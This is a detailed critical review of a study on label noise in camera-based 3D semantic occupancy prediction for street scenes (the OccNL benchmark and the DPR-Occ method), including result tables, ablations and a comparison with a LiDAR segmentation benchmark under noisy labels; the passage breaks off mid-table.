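Li and colleagues tested how extreme label noise affects training on street scenes. They corrupted the voxel labels of SemanticKITTI, trained an existing occupancy model on them and scored it on cleaned labels. At 90 percent noise, the model lost 43 percent of its IoU for occupied space and 54 percent of its mIoU. Their proposed training method, DPR-Occ, recovered most of the lost IoU but only about a quarter of the lost mIoU.

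### Cleaned labels for evaluation

The benchmark, OccNL, uses ten SemanticKITTI drives with 3,834 scenes for training and an eleventh drive with 815 scenes for evaluation. It has 20 possible labels, including "empty".

The standard labels contain the trails of moving objects, so Li and colleagues remove the trails before scoring. They change a voxel's label from a moving object to "empty" unless the voxel lies within the object's position in the current scan. Xia and colleagues, whose method they adapt, mark these voxels as unlabelled instead. Scoring software normally skips unlabelled voxels, but in OccNL a model that predicts a car where a trail was removed gets a false positive.

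The cleaned labels are still imperfect. *nuCraft* found road surfaces that were too thick in another dataset, and removing trails would not correct this kind of error. *Semantic Scene Completion using Local Deep Implicit Functions on LiDAR Data* also discards the "free" labels in the laser shadow of moving objects, which the published OccNL rule does not do. The official SemanticKITTI server was still scoring on the original labels when Xia and colleagues wrote in 2023, so OccNL scores are not directly comparable with its leaderboard.

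### Randomly changed voxel labels

For the synthetic noise, a random draw decides whether each occupied voxel's label changes. If it does, the new label is equally likely to be any of the 19 others, including "empty". Empty voxels change at a thousandth of that rate, always to an occupied class. Li and colleagues chose this low rate to keep the scene's structure from collapsing. They call 50 percent noise "light", 70 percent "moderate" and 90 percent "heavy".

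| Outcome | 50% noise | 70% noise | 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied voxel keeps its true class | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Occupied voxel gets a particular wrong label | 2.6% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Occupied voxel still has some occupied label | 97.4% | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| Empty voxel gets an occupied label | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.09% |

The third row follows from the first two, because only one of the 19 possible wrong labels is "empty". At 90 percent noise, most class names are wrong, but the labels still correctly mark more than 95 percent of the occupied voxels as occupied and nearly all of the empty ones as empty. The 90 percent figure therefore mainly measures errors in the class names rather than in the shape of the scene.

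The random draws are also independent. On a car with 500 voxels, 90 percent noise leaves about 50 "car" labels and adds about 24 of every other label, so "car" is still clearly the most common. Li and colleagues justify the noise by pointing to the ambiguity of sparse, distant laser points and to misalignment between images and 3D data. But such errors would affect neighbouring voxels together, and distant objects more than close ones.

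The noise does drastically change how often each label occurs. Based on the class shares given earlier, 90 percent noise reduces vegetation labels from 39.3 to about 6.8 percent of the occupied voxels and raises person labels from 0.07 to about 4.7 percent. A model can no longer learn from label frequencies that people are rare.

### Three levels of trailing noise

A second set of experiments leaves out the random changes and uses the trails of moving objects instead. Li and colleagues define three levels:

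- "Mild" means the standard SemanticKITTI labels, with trails from the 70 following scans.
- "Moderate" adds the 70 preceding scans, so that the trails cover about fourteen seconds of driving instead of seven.
- "Severe" also thickens the moving objects and their trails by giving the same label to the six voxels that share a face with each of their voxels. This adds 20 centimetres on every side.

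The mild noise level consists entirely of errors found in the published dataset, so anyone who trains on the standard labels trains on these errors. The other two levels exaggerate them. All three affect only a small part of the scene, but the wrong labels form connected shapes that look like real objects.

### ProtoOcc without protection against noise

Li and colleagues trained ProtoOcc, a model that Kim, Kang and colleagues describe in *ProtoOcc* (2024). It estimates the depth of each part of a camera image and uses these estimates to place the image's features in a 3D grid. One branch then processes small neighbourhoods in 3D, and another processes larger areas in a flattened view from above. A preliminary classifier assigns a class to each voxel of the combined grid.

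ProtoOcc next builds a prototype for each class, a list of numbers that summarises the class's features. It averages the features of all voxels that the preliminary classifier assigned to the class in the current scene, then combines the result with a running average from earlier scenes, so that classes missing from the current scene still have a prototype. To make the final prediction, the network compares each voxel's features with masks it derives from the prototypes.

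Two parts of ProtoOcc's training are relevant to the noise test. ProtoOcc trains its depth estimate on laser points projected onto the images, not on voxel labels. Li and colleagues state that their remaining settings match ProtoOcc's, so this information about surfaces presumably stayed intact at every noise rate. ProtoOcc also inserts random errors into the preliminary classification during training, to make the final step less sensitive to them. This protects against the model's own mistakes rather than wrong labels, and it added only 0.4 points of mIoU in a test on another dataset.

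The table shows the results of plain training, with each score also given as a share of the score without noise.

| Noise rate | IoU | Share of clean IoU | mIoU | Share of clean mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.39 | 100% | 13.85 | 100% |
| 20% | 36.62 | 98% | 14.20 | 103% |
| 50% | 36.00 | 96% | 12.52 | 90% |
| 70% | 33.39 | 89% | 10.73 | 77% |
| 90% | 21.20 | 57% | 6.41 | 46% |

With up to 50 percent noise, the model locates occupied space almost as well as before but classifies it less accurately. Li and colleagues conclude that semantic information degrades before geometry. This holds in their experiment, but the type of noise they used makes that result more likely. At 50 percent, half of the class names are wrong, while 97 percent of occupied voxels are still labelled as occupied. Real annotators more often overlook whole objects, and such noise could damage geometry first.

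The fall in IoU at 90 percent noise is harder to explain, because the labels for occupied and empty space are still mostly correct. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the model would detect about 54 percent of occupied voxels after training on clean labels and 35 percent after training with 90 percent noise.

The slight rise in mIoU at 20 percent noise comes from trucks, whose IoU jumps from 5.19 to 21.89. That jump alone adds 0.88 points to mIoU, while the average IoU of the other 18 classes falls from 14.3 to 13.8. Noise is unlikely to make a model four times as good at recognising trucks, so the jump probably reflects chance differences between training runs. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, so any difference in their tables smaller than 0.88 points is hard to interpret.

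### A low score to begin with

An mIoU of 13.85 without label noise is low. Kim and colleagues got almost the same result on SemanticKITTI, 13.89, with a larger image network, so poor training by Li and colleagues does not explain the low score. *VoxDet* reports 47.27 IoU and 18.47 mIoU from camera images on the server's hidden test scenes, and 63.0 IoU and 26.0 mIoU from laser scans. These scores are only roughly comparable with OccNL's because the labels and scenes differ, but newer camera models clearly do better than ProtoOcc, and laser input raises scores further.

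ProtoOcc was attractive because it is fast and already computes the prototypes that DPR-Occ uses. It needs about 72 milliseconds per SemanticKITTI scene, less than a third of the time of the next fastest model in Kim and colleagues' comparison. Its low SemanticKITTI score reflects the difficulty of the task as much as the quality of the model, since ProtoOcc scores 39.56 mIoU on Occ3D-nuScenes, a dataset with voxels twice as wide, views from several cameras and different classes.

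A low starting score limits what the noise test can show. Two of the 19 classes, motorcyclists and "other ground", have an IoU of zero even without noise, so noise cannot lower their scores. Nobody has tested whether a stronger model would keep the same proportion of its score.

### How DPR-Occ chooses candidate classes

DPR-Occ stands for "Dual-source Partial-label Reasoning for Occupancy". It adds partial-label and negative learning to ProtoOcc's ordinary training, and lasts 20 epochs.

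The first 12 epochs are a warm-up on the noisy labels, as in DivideMix. Meanwhile, the software maintains an EMA (exponential moving average) teacher, a copy of the model whose weights are a running average of the trained model's weights. After each training step,

new teacher weights = 0.999 × old teacher weights + 0.001 × current model weights

With 3,834 scenes and 16 scenes per step, an epoch has about 240 steps, and the latest epoch contributes only about a fifth of the average that forms the teacher's weights. A batch of misleading labels can therefore hardly change the teacher's predictions. But if the model makes the same error throughout the warm-up, the teacher will make it too.

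From epoch 13 on, the software builds a set of candidate classes for every voxel from two lists. The first contains the K classes to which the teacher gives the highest probability. The second contains the K classes whose prototypes are most similar to the voxel's features, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. A class becomes a candidate if it appears on either list. K shrinks by two per epoch until it reaches its minimum:

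K = max(2, 9 − 2 × (epoch − 13))

| Epoch | K | Possible number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 9 | 9 to 18 |
| 14 | 7 | 7 to 14 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 to 10 |
| 16 | 3 | 3 to 6 |
| 17 to 20 | 2 | 2 to 4 |

In epoch 13, the set is likely to contain the true class but rules out little, since there are only 20 classes. By epoch 17, it is much more informative but also more likely to exclude the true class.

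Differences between the two lists can be useful, but both lists come from the same teacher. The teacher's prototypes are averages over the voxels that the network has assigned to each class. If training on noisy labels causes the network to stop predicting bicycles, the bicycle prototype receives no new bicycle features, and the second list may not restore the class.

Three losses are then added to the ordinary one, with equal weight:

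- The partial-label loss is, for each voxel, the average of −ln p over the candidates.
- The negative-learning loss is the average of −ln(1 − p) over all other classes.
- The distillation loss trains the model to match the teacher's probabilities for every class except the recorded one. The software removes the recorded label from both outputs, rescales the remaining 19 probabilities so that they add up to 1, and penalises differences between them.

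The distillation loss uses a temperature of 3, which makes both sets of probabilities more even so that less likely classes also count. When the recorded label is wrong, the true class is among the remaining 19, and the model can learn the teacher's estimate of it without interference from that label.

Unlike CA2C, DPR-Occ never stops using the noisy labels. The ordinary loss continues to train the model on them until the end.

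### One voxel in epoch 17

Suppose a voxel belongs to a parked car 40 metres away but is labelled "fence". The teacher's two most probable classes are "empty" and "vegetation", while the voxel's features are most similar to the prototypes of "car" and "truck". The candidate set contains all four classes, so it includes the true class only because of the prototypes. With invented probabilities for the current model, the two main losses affect its predictions as follows.

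| Class | Model's probability | Target of the ordinary loss | Target of the partial-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Vegetation | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Car | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fence | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| The other 15 classes together | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The partial-label loss is lowest when the candidates share the probability equally. Each of the four candidates therefore has a target of 0.25, and the loss does not favor "car" over "truck".

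If the ordinary loss is cross-entropy, the strength of each pull is the difference between the target and the model's probability. The ordinary loss then pulls "fence" up with a strength of 0.90, and the partial-label loss pulls it down with a strength of 0.10. Negative learning adds less than 0.01 to the downward pull, because it averages over 16 excluded classes. The distillation loss does not affect "fence", so the net pull on this voxel is toward the wrong label.

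DPR-Occ can still help, because the wrong labels differ from voxel to voxel while the candidates tend to stay the same. Take many car voxels that look alike to the model and have the same four candidates. At 90 percent noise, 10 percent of them have the label "car" and 4.7 percent have each other label. With the ordinary loss alone, the best probabilities would be 0.10 for "car" and 0.047 for every other class. With the partial-label loss added, they are halfway between those values and the candidates' equal shares:

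| Class | Ordinary loss alone | With the partial-label loss |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.100 | 0.175 |
| Each of the other three candidates | 0.047 | 0.149 |
| Each of the 16 excluded classes | 0.047 | 0.024 |

The excluded classes' combined share falls from 76 to 38 percent. "Car" still leads the other candidates only because it is slightly more common among the noisy labels. The candidate set narrows the choice, but the choice among the remaining classes depends on the noisy labels and the teacher's ranking in the distillation loss.

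If neither list had included "car", its best probability would have dropped to 0.05, below the 0.149 for each of four wrong candidates. The method would then have made a correct answer less likely. Li and colleagues show a similar failure at 90 percent noise, where the model classifies a distant car as vegetation. They attribute it to the car's ambiguous appearance and surroundings.

This arithmetic is a simplified model of the training. ProtoOcc's ordinary loss combines cross-entropy with several other terms, some of which score the overlap of whole regions instead of single voxels. A real network also cannot give every group of similar voxels its best probabilities.

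### Scores with DPR-Occ

The next table compares DPR-Occ with plain training under the synthetic noise.

| Noise rate | IoU: plain | IoU: DPR-Occ | mIoU: plain | mIoU: DPR-Occ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36.00 | 35.78 | 12.52 | 12.95 |
| 70% | 33.39 | 35.86 | 10.73 | 11.47 |
| 90% | 21.20 | 35.03 | 6.41 | 8.23 |

DPR-Occ makes little difference at 50 percent noise. At 90 percent, it raises IoU by 13.83 points, to within 2.4 points of the clean-training score. This is by far the largest effect in the study, about five times the drop in plain training's IoU between 50 and 70 percent noise, and it is unlikely to be chance. The mIoU gain of 1.82 points is also more than twice what the erratic truck score contributed at 20 percent noise. But the model keeps only 59 percent of its clean-training mIoU, which was already low, so it predicts roughly where things are but identifies them correctly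 much less often.

At 90 percent noise, the five loss functions and training methods that Li and colleagues borrowed from image classification all scored below 6 mIoU, worse than plain training. Li and colleagues did not test DPR-Occ at 0 or 20 percent synthetic noise, so its effect on performance when labels are mostly correct is unknown.

The trailing-noise results give a hint of that cost.

| Trailing noise | IoU: DPR-Occ | mIoU: DPR-Occ |
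|---|---|---|
| Mild | 34.94 | 13.82 |
| Moderate | 35.73 | 13.42 |
| Severe | 35.70 | 13.67 |

With mild trailing noise, DPR-Occ's mIoU was almost the same as that of plain training without added noise, but its IoU was 2.45 points lower. The trailing noise probably didn't cause this drop, because the five borrowed methods trained on the same labels and reached an IoU of 36.7 to 37.3. Their IoU was also higher than DPR-Occ's at the other two noise levels, though sometimes by only 0.03 points. DPR-Occ had the highest mIoU at all three levels.

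Li and colleagues take the steady mIoU as confirmation that DPR-Occ separates the meaning of objects from trailing artefacts. But they published no plain-training result for any level of trailing noise, and plain training might have been just as steady. *Semantic Scene Completion using Local Deep Implicit Functions on LiDAR Data* found almost no difference in occupied IoU between standard labels and labels without trails, because static objects dominate the scene. It did expect a significant difference in the class scores. Training ProtoOcc once on the standard labels and once on the cleaned ones, then scoring both on the cleaned validation scenes, would show how much the trails lower its scores without DPR-Occ.

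### Removing and changing parts of the method

In an ablation study, researchers remove or change parts of a method to see which ones matter. Li and colleagues did this mostly at 70 percent synthetic noise.

| Version | IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 33.39 | 10.73 |
| Plain + partial-label loss | 35.57 | 11.42 |
| Plain + partial-label and negative losses | 36.07 | 11.31 |
| Full DPR-Occ | 35.86 | 11.47 |
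| Candidates from the teacher's predictions only | 35.88 | 10.86 |
| Candidates from the prototypes only | 36.24 | 11.31 |
| K always 2 | 29.43 | 10.59 |
| K always 5 | 36.43 | 11.15 |
| K always 9 | 34.26 | 11.56 |
| K chosen at random | 35.47 | 11.43 |
| Warm-up of 6 epochs | 31.71 | 11.02 |
| Warm-up of 8 epochs | 33.15 | 11.55 |
| Warm-up of 10 epochs | 33.80 | 11.44 |
| Warm-up of 14 epochs | 35.96 | 11.28 |
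| Warm-up of 16 epochs | 33.65 | 11.03 |
| Warm-up of 18 epochs | 28.62 | 9.27 |

The partial-label loss accounts for 0.69 points of the 0.74-point gain in mIoU. Negative learning and distillation together add the other 0.05 points, which is far too little to show that they help. This fits the single-voxel calculation, where negative learning hardly affected the wrong label.

The prototypes alone reach 11.31 mIoU. Adding the teacher's predictions raises that by only 0.16 points and lowers IoU by 0.38, although Li and colleagues call the two sources of candidates "highly complementary". The prototypes seem to matter more than the predictions, but even that is uncertain without repeated runs.

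Evidence for the shrinking candidate set is mixed. At 70 percent noise, choosing the number of candidate classes, K, at random works about as well as the schedule, and keeping K at 9 throughout gives a slightly higher mIoU. Using a narrow set from the start gives an IoU four points below plain training. At 50 percent noise, the schedule has a much clearer advantage, with 35.78 IoU and 12.95 mIoU against 32.21 and 11.48 for a constant K of 9, which also does worse than plain training. Starting with a wide set is probably sensible when the teacher is unreliable, but the experiments don't establish that the particular schedule matters.

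The length of the warm-up has a larger effect on IoU. Warm-ups of 12 and 14 epochs give almost the same result, but one of 18 epochs leaves the model worse than plain training on both measures. With the 18-epoch warm-up, the new losses are used for only two epochs, with 7 or 9 classes per list and after the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its original value. The model may not have had time to adjust to them.

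None of these ablations covers 90 percent noise, where DPR-Occ has its largest effect. The partial-label loss raises IoU by about two points at 70 percent noise, but no experiment shows which part of the method recovers nearly 14 points at 90 percent. Li and colleagues credit the teacher's stability and the restriction to a few candidate classes. Both explanations are plausible, but separating their effects would require runs at 90 percent with each part removed.

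The ablations also used the 815 cleaned scenes used for the final scores, and the full method's entry is identical in both sets of results. Li and colleagues chose 12 warm-up epochs as the best compromise based on those scenes, so the method benefited indirectly from correct labels. An engineer whose labels were 90 percent wrong would need a trusted set to make the same choice. The effect on the scores is probably small, since several of the settings score similarly, but 18 warm-up epochs would have done much worse, and without correct labels the engineer could have missed it.

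### Publication, code and replication

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology library lists the paper by Li and colleagues as a preprint dated 6 March 2026. They say the benchmark and source code will become public. No later version or independent replication seems to have appeared.

The printed formulas average the partial-label and negative-learning losses over all voxels but sum the distillation loss. With 2.1 million voxels in a scene, a literal sum could easily outweigh the other losses. The researchers' code presumably averages this loss too, or scales it down in some other way. Anyone repeating the work from the text alone, without checking the code, will have to guess which.

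## Which objects are lost first

At 90 percent noise, DPR-Occ fails to recognise people, bicyclists, bicycles and trucks in OccNL's test scenes, with an IoU of 0.00 for each class. The IoU for motorcyclists is also 0.00, but it was 0.00 even after plain training on clean labels. The IoU for cars is 14.78, about half of the 28.48 that plain training reaches on clean labels, while the IoU for road is still 52.14. The table shows 13 of the 19 classes from the tests by Li and colleagues.

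| Class | Plain: clean | Plain: 20% | Plain: 50% | Plain: 70% | Plain: 90% | DPR-Occ: 50% | DPR-Occ: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 59.76 | 59.05 | 58.42 | 56.56 | 47.70 | 58.27 | 52.14 |
| Terrain | 31.73 | 32.05 | 30.62 | 29.59 | 19.78 | 31.99 | 29.96 |
| Car | 28.48 | 29.76 | 28.91 | 24.95 | 13.59 | 28.31 | 14.78 |
| Vegetation | 19.11 | 18.39 | 17.95 | 15.07 | 5.92 | 19.26 | 16.73 |
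| Building | 15.15 | 14.95 | 14.52 | 13.69 | 5.56 | 15.00 | 14.62 |
| Bicyclist | 13.23 | 9.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.04 | 0.00 |
| Other vehicle | 11.30 | 13.77 | 12.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.92 | 0.00 |
| Fence | 6.53 | 7.05 | 7.19 | 5.67 | 1.02 | 7.46 | 1.30 |
| Person | 5.93 | 4.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Truck | 5.19 | 21.89 | 16.72 | 10.82 | 0.00 | 16.33 | 0.00 |
| Pole | 4.48 | 1.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
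| Motorcycle | 2.99 | 3.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.51 | 0.00 |
| Bicycle | 2.29 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under plain training, the model no longer detects people or bicyclists at 50 percent noise, OccNL's "light" level. DPR-Occ barely detects them at that level and fails to detect either at 70 percent. The five methods adapted from image classification score zero on both classes at all three noise levels.

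At 90 percent noise, plain training and DPR-Occ score zero on the same 11 classes. DPR-Occ's gain of 1.82 points in mIoU over plain training therefore comes entirely from classes where plain training scores above zero. Vegetation, terrain and buildings account for 87 percent of the gain. The score for parking areas falls from 5.02 with plain training to 0.20 with DPR-Occ.

Li and colleagues write that DPR-Occ "preserves the scene's structural integrity and sparse semantics" at this noise level. The IoU of 35.03 for occupied space supports the claim about structure, but the class scores are hard to reconcile with the claim about sparse semantics. Cars are the only moving objects that score above zero, and poles, tree trunks and traffic signs also score zero.

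### Braking for an obstacle of unknown class

A car may still be able to avoid people even if its perception model scores zero on them. If the model classifies a pedestrian's voxels as vegetation, the planner still receives an obstacle and can brake for it. Li and colleagues make a similar argument about a distant car that DPR-Occ mistook for vegetation. The model still reconstructed most of the road and vegetation around the car, which they consider a safer fallback for navigation than the fragmented scenes from the other methods.

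This reply works only if the model still marks the voxels of people as occupied, and we can't tell from the published scores whether it does. As calculated earlier, losing every person would lower the IoU of occupied space by at most 0.07 points, while DPR-Occ's IoU at 90 percent noise is 2.36 points below that of plain training on clean labels. The IoU would be practically the same whether the model marked every pedestrian as an obstacle or none of them.

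Li and colleagues could settle the question with their existing predictions by counting how many of the true person voxels the model assigns to any occupied class. Even a high count would answer only part of the objection. A planner can stop for an unidentified obstacle in its lane, but it has no basis for predicting that a person at the kerb might step into the road if the model has misclassified that person as a bush.

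### Why "empty" replaces the rarer classes

The noise in OccNL affects occupied and empty voxels very differently, and this alone is enough to make a well-trained model erase uncertain objects. The calculation below is not in the paper. It assumes that the model minimises cross-entropy with equal weight on every voxel, learns the exact probabilities of the noisy labels, and predicts the most probable label.

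Let p(c) be the probability that a voxel belongs to the occupied class c, given the images, and p(empty) the probability that it is empty. In OccNL, labels change with probability η for occupied voxels and η/1,000 for empty ones. The probabilities of the noisy labels are then

q(c) = (1 − η) p(c) + (η/19) × [1 − p(empty) − p(c)] + (η/19,000) p(empty)

q(empty) = (1 − η/1,000) p(empty) + (η/19) × [1 − p(empty)]

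Subtracting one from the other removes most of the terms. The label c is more probable than "empty" only if

p(c)/p(empty) > (1 − 20η/19,000)/(1 − 20η/19)

Without noise, the right-hand side is 1, so the model picks whichever is more probable. Noise shrinks the denominator but hardly changes the numerator.

| Noise rate | How many times as probable as "empty" a class must be | Required probability if only that class and "empty" are possible |
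|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 20% | 1.3 | 56% |
| 50% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 70% | 3.8 | 79% |
| 90% | 19 | 95% |

Suppose that, given the images, a voxel has an 80 percent chance of being part of a person and a 20 percent chance of being empty. A large set of such voxels would have the following labels.

| Noise rate | "Person" | "Empty" | The 18 other classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
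| 50% | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| 70% | 24% | 23% | 53% |
| 90% | 8% | 24% | 68% |

At 90 percent noise, 76 percent of these labels still mark the voxel as occupied, but they are spread over 19 classes. "Empty" is therefore the most common single label, and the model predicts free space where a person is probably standing.

The order among the occupied classes does not change, as under symmetric noise, so under these assumptions a voxel that loses its correct class becomes empty rather than another object. This weakens the argument about braking, at least for plain training.

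It also suggests a simple remedy, which is to add up the probabilities of all 19 occupied classes before comparing the sum with "empty". The noise then has almost no effect on the answer. Even at 90 percent noise, the model would mark a voxel as occupied whenever its true probability of being empty is below about 48 percent. Li and colleagues report no test of this.

The thresholds explain fairly well which classes disappear. A camera shows clearly where the road surface is, so "empty" is rarely a plausible label for road voxels. For a pedestrian 30 metres away, the model may be unsure of the distance by several voxels, so each voxel that might contain the person might also be empty. Poles, bicycles and signs are thin, so most of their voxels border free space.

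A class's score on clean labels is a poorer guide to how early the class is lost. Bicyclists start at 13.23 and are lost at 50 percent noise, while fences start at 6.53 and still score 5.67 at 70 percent.

The thresholds could also explain the puzzling fall in the IoU of occupied space at 90 percent noise. If they do, most of the model's errors should be missed objects rather than false alarms. With no false alarms, an IoU of 21.20 would mean that the model finds only 21 percent of the occupied voxels. The published scores do not separate the two kinds of error.

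Li and colleagues explain the failure of the adapted methods in a partly similar way. They believe that once noise has made the class names about equally frequent, methods that reweight the loss amplify the dominance of empty voxels. The calculation shows that empty voxels can dominate even without reweighting.

### How far ProtoOcc's loss matches the assumption

In ProtoOcc, Kim and colleagues use cross-entropy for classification, but they train the voxel masks of the individual classes with three other losses. The Dice and Lovász losses are the overlap terms mentioned earlier. The third, focal loss, is a form of cross-entropy that gives less weight to voxels the model already gets right. Kim and colleagues mention no class weights. Li and colleagues write that they replaced cross-entropy in both the "voxel-wise and query-driven" parts of the model to adapt the other methods, so their version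 may rely more heavily on cross-entropy.

Focal loss should not change the thresholds much. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and if its settings are the same for every class, a more probable label always gets a higher output.

The noise also undermines the overlap losses, which normally protect small classes. They penalize a model that ignores people because its predictions have no overlap with the "person" labels, however few there are. But at 50 percent, the noise puts the label "person" on 2.6 percent of all other occupied voxels, which is far more voxels than people fill. The Dice score is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the two masks. Based on the class shares given earlier, a mask that covers exactly the people scores about 0.03 on the noisy labels, while one that covers all occupied space scores 0.05. At 90 percent noise, the scores are 0.003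 and 0.09, so the overlap losses don't reward the model for singling out people at either noise level.

The figures of 2.1, 3.8 and 19 are approximate for ProtoOcc, and they don't describe DPR-Occ, whose added losses pull the model toward the candidate classes. Repeating the 90 percent run with empty voxels relabeled at the same rate as occupied ones would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the model should no longer predict "empty" in place of people for this reason, though the much larger number of false objects would create other problems.

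### People and vehicles under trailing noise

Trailing noise causes the opposite error by giving empty voxels the labels of moving objects. People do not disappear, and their IoU ranges from 2.63 to 6.63 across the three noise levels and six methods, compared with 5.93 for plain training without added noise.

DPR-Occ does poorly on people here despite having the highest mIoU. Of the six methods, it scores lowest on people at the mild (4.46) and moderate (3.34) levels, though second highest at the severe level. It also scores lowest on cars at the mild and moderate levels.

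DPR-Occ's lead in mIoU depends heavily on trucks, the class whose score varied erratically for no clear reason in the synthetic tests. At the moderate noise level, DPR-Occ scores 15.34 on trucks, while three of the five adapted methods score between 5 and 7. If trucks are left out of the average, all three of those methods score higher than DPR-Occ. Its scores on bicyclists are similarly erratic, at 4.36, 0.79 and 3.95 as the noise increases.

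### A laser benchmark in which the road disappears

Kong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on laser scans in *Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels* and found almost the reverse pattern. In their benchmark, DGLSS-NL, a model assigns one of ten classes to each laser point. There is no "empty" class, because a laser point exists only where the beam has hit something.

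The researchers corrupted 10, 20 or 50 percent of the SemanticKITTI training labels with symmetric noise that always changes a selected label to a different class. They tested the models on clean labels from SemanticKITTI and from two datasets not used in training, nuScenes and SemanticPOSS, which comes from Chinese cities. They stopped at 50 percent because they believed a model could not learn anything meaningful above that level, although the theoretical limit for ten classes is 90 percent.

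*Single Domain Generalization for LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2023; a different team from ProtoOcc's) introduced DGLSS, a method for training models to work in places and with sensors missing from their training data. DGLSS has no protection against label noise, so it serves as the plain-training baseline here. The table gives its mIoU.

| Noise rate | SemanticKITTI | nuScenes | SemanticPOSS |
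|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.06 | 42.28 | 49.09 |
| 2% | 55.70 | 34.96 | 41.81 |
| 5% | 54.75 | 36.42 | 44.28 |
| 10% | 32.99 | 21.76 | 22.29 |
| 50% | 10.86 | 7.53 | 9.38 |

Kong and colleagues state that noise does more damage when a model moves to an unfamiliar domain. This is true at low noise rates. At 2 percent noise, the model keeps 96 percent of its clean score on SemanticKITTI but only 83 percent on nuScenes. The gap nearly disappears at 50 percent noise, where the model keeps 18 to 19 percent on all three datasets.

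On SemanticKITTI, the mIoU falls by 3.3 points between 0 and 5 percent noise and by another 21.8 points between 5 and 10 percent, which is too sudden for a gradual loss of quality. The class scores, which include those for the researchers' own method, DuNe, explain this drop.

| Class | Plain: 10% | Plain: 20% | Plain: 50% | DuNe: 10% | DuNe: 20% | DuNe: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 91.70 | 91.32 | 90.84 |
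| Vegetation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 83.19 | 84.99 | 81.46 |
| Sidewalk | 65.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 62.19 | 60.83 | 61.24 |
| Terrain | 69.00 | 49.84 | 0.00 | 68.25 | 64.45 | 59.62 |
| Car | 91.44 | 92.24 | 0.38 | 92.92 | 92.76 | 90.05 |
| Other vehicle | 34.53 | 37.57 | 45.74 | 51.14 | 44.79 | 36.48 |
| Pedestrian | 30.13 | 29.85 | 32.68 | 50.78 | 47.92 | 42.78 |
| Truck | 19.63 | 53.12 | 21.47 | 54.59 | 17.46 | 41.72 |
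| Motorcycle | 19.38 | 20.82 | 8.24 | 13.24 | 27.19 | 19.33 |
| Bicycle | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

When 10 percent of the labels are wrong, plain training produces a model that cannot recognise roads, even though 90 percent of the road labels are correct. At 20 percent noise, the model also fails to recognise sidewalks, and at 50 percent, cars and terrain. The score for pedestrians hardly changes.

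### Class weights as a possible cause

The most likely explanation is that the training loss gives rare classes much more weight. Kong and colleagues say they use a weighted cross-entropy to handle class imbalance, but they do not give the weights, so the rest of this explanation is inferred from their scores.

Weighted cross-entropy multiplies the loss on each label by a weight w for that label's class. The loss is lowest when the model's output for each class k is proportional to w(k) × q(k), where q(k) is again the probability of the noisy label. For a point that is certainly on the road, the label "road" has a probability of 1 − η and each of the nine other labels has a probability of η/9. The model will assign the point to a rare class if

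w(rare)/w(road) > 9(1 − η)/η

At 10 percent noise, the right-hand side is 81, so the model assigns every road point to a rare class if that class has more than 81 times the weight of "road".

| Noise rate | Weight ratio above which a frequent class disappears | Frequent classes that first disappear at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 441 | None |
| 5% | 171 | None |
| 10% | 81 | Road, vegetation |
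| 20% | 36 | Sidewalk |
| 50% | 9 | Car, terrain |

Kong and colleagues published no class scores for 2 and 5 percent, but losing road or vegetation would have lowered the mIoU by eight or nine points, much more than it fell. Under this explanation, the largest weight is 81 to 171 times that of road and vegetation, 36 to 81 times that of sidewalk, and 9 to 36 times that of car and terrain.

Weights that decrease with frequency would produce this order, but they can't be exactly inversely proportional to frequency. Vegetation fills about 560 times as many voxels as people do. If that ratio is similar for laser points, exactly inverse weights would have made vegetation disappear at 2 percent noise.

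The bicycle scores are separate evidence. The model has to assign the missing road and vegetation points to some class, and hundreds of thousands of false points would ruin that class's IoU. Pedestrians, cars, sidewalks and the rest keep scores of 19 or more at 10 percent noise, so bicycle is the only class that could have absorbed most of the road. If a model labels most of a scene "bicycle", the IoU for bicycles is roughly their share of all points, which is tiny and depends on the dataset rather than the noise rate. The scores fit this closely. Across the three noise rates, they are 0.08, 0.06 and 0.06 on SemanticKITTI, 0.02 each time on nuScenes, and 4.60, 4.58 and 4.38 on SemanticPOSS.

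Anyone with the code could check the weights directly or train the model once without them at 10 percent noise. Dividing the trained model's outputs by the weights before choosing a class might be a sufficient test. If the model then predicted road and vegetation again, the labels would have been good enough for it to learn those classes.

### DuNe's scores

DuNe keeps all the frequent classes. It creates two versions of each laser scan. The "strong" version swaps part of the scan with another scan and adds rotated copies of objects, using an existing technique called PolarMix, while the "weak" version keeps the original layout. DuNe also makes a copy of each version with one row of laser measurements removed. Training then penalises differences between the features that the network computes for these versions.

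The classes the network predicts for a point across the different versions become its candidate labels, and negative learning lowers the probabilities of the other classes. DuNe takes this part from NPN, a method for image classification. The table compares the mIoU of DuNe with that of NPN and two other adapted methods.

| Method | SemanticKITTI: 10% | nuScenes: 10% | SemanticPOSS: 10% | SemanticKITTI: 50% | nuScenes: 50% | SemanticPOSS: 50% |
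|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 32.99 | 21.76 | 22.29 | 10.86 | 7.53 | 9.38 |
| TCL | 19.59 | 18.98 | 22.11 | 10.37 | 11.28 | 10.19 |
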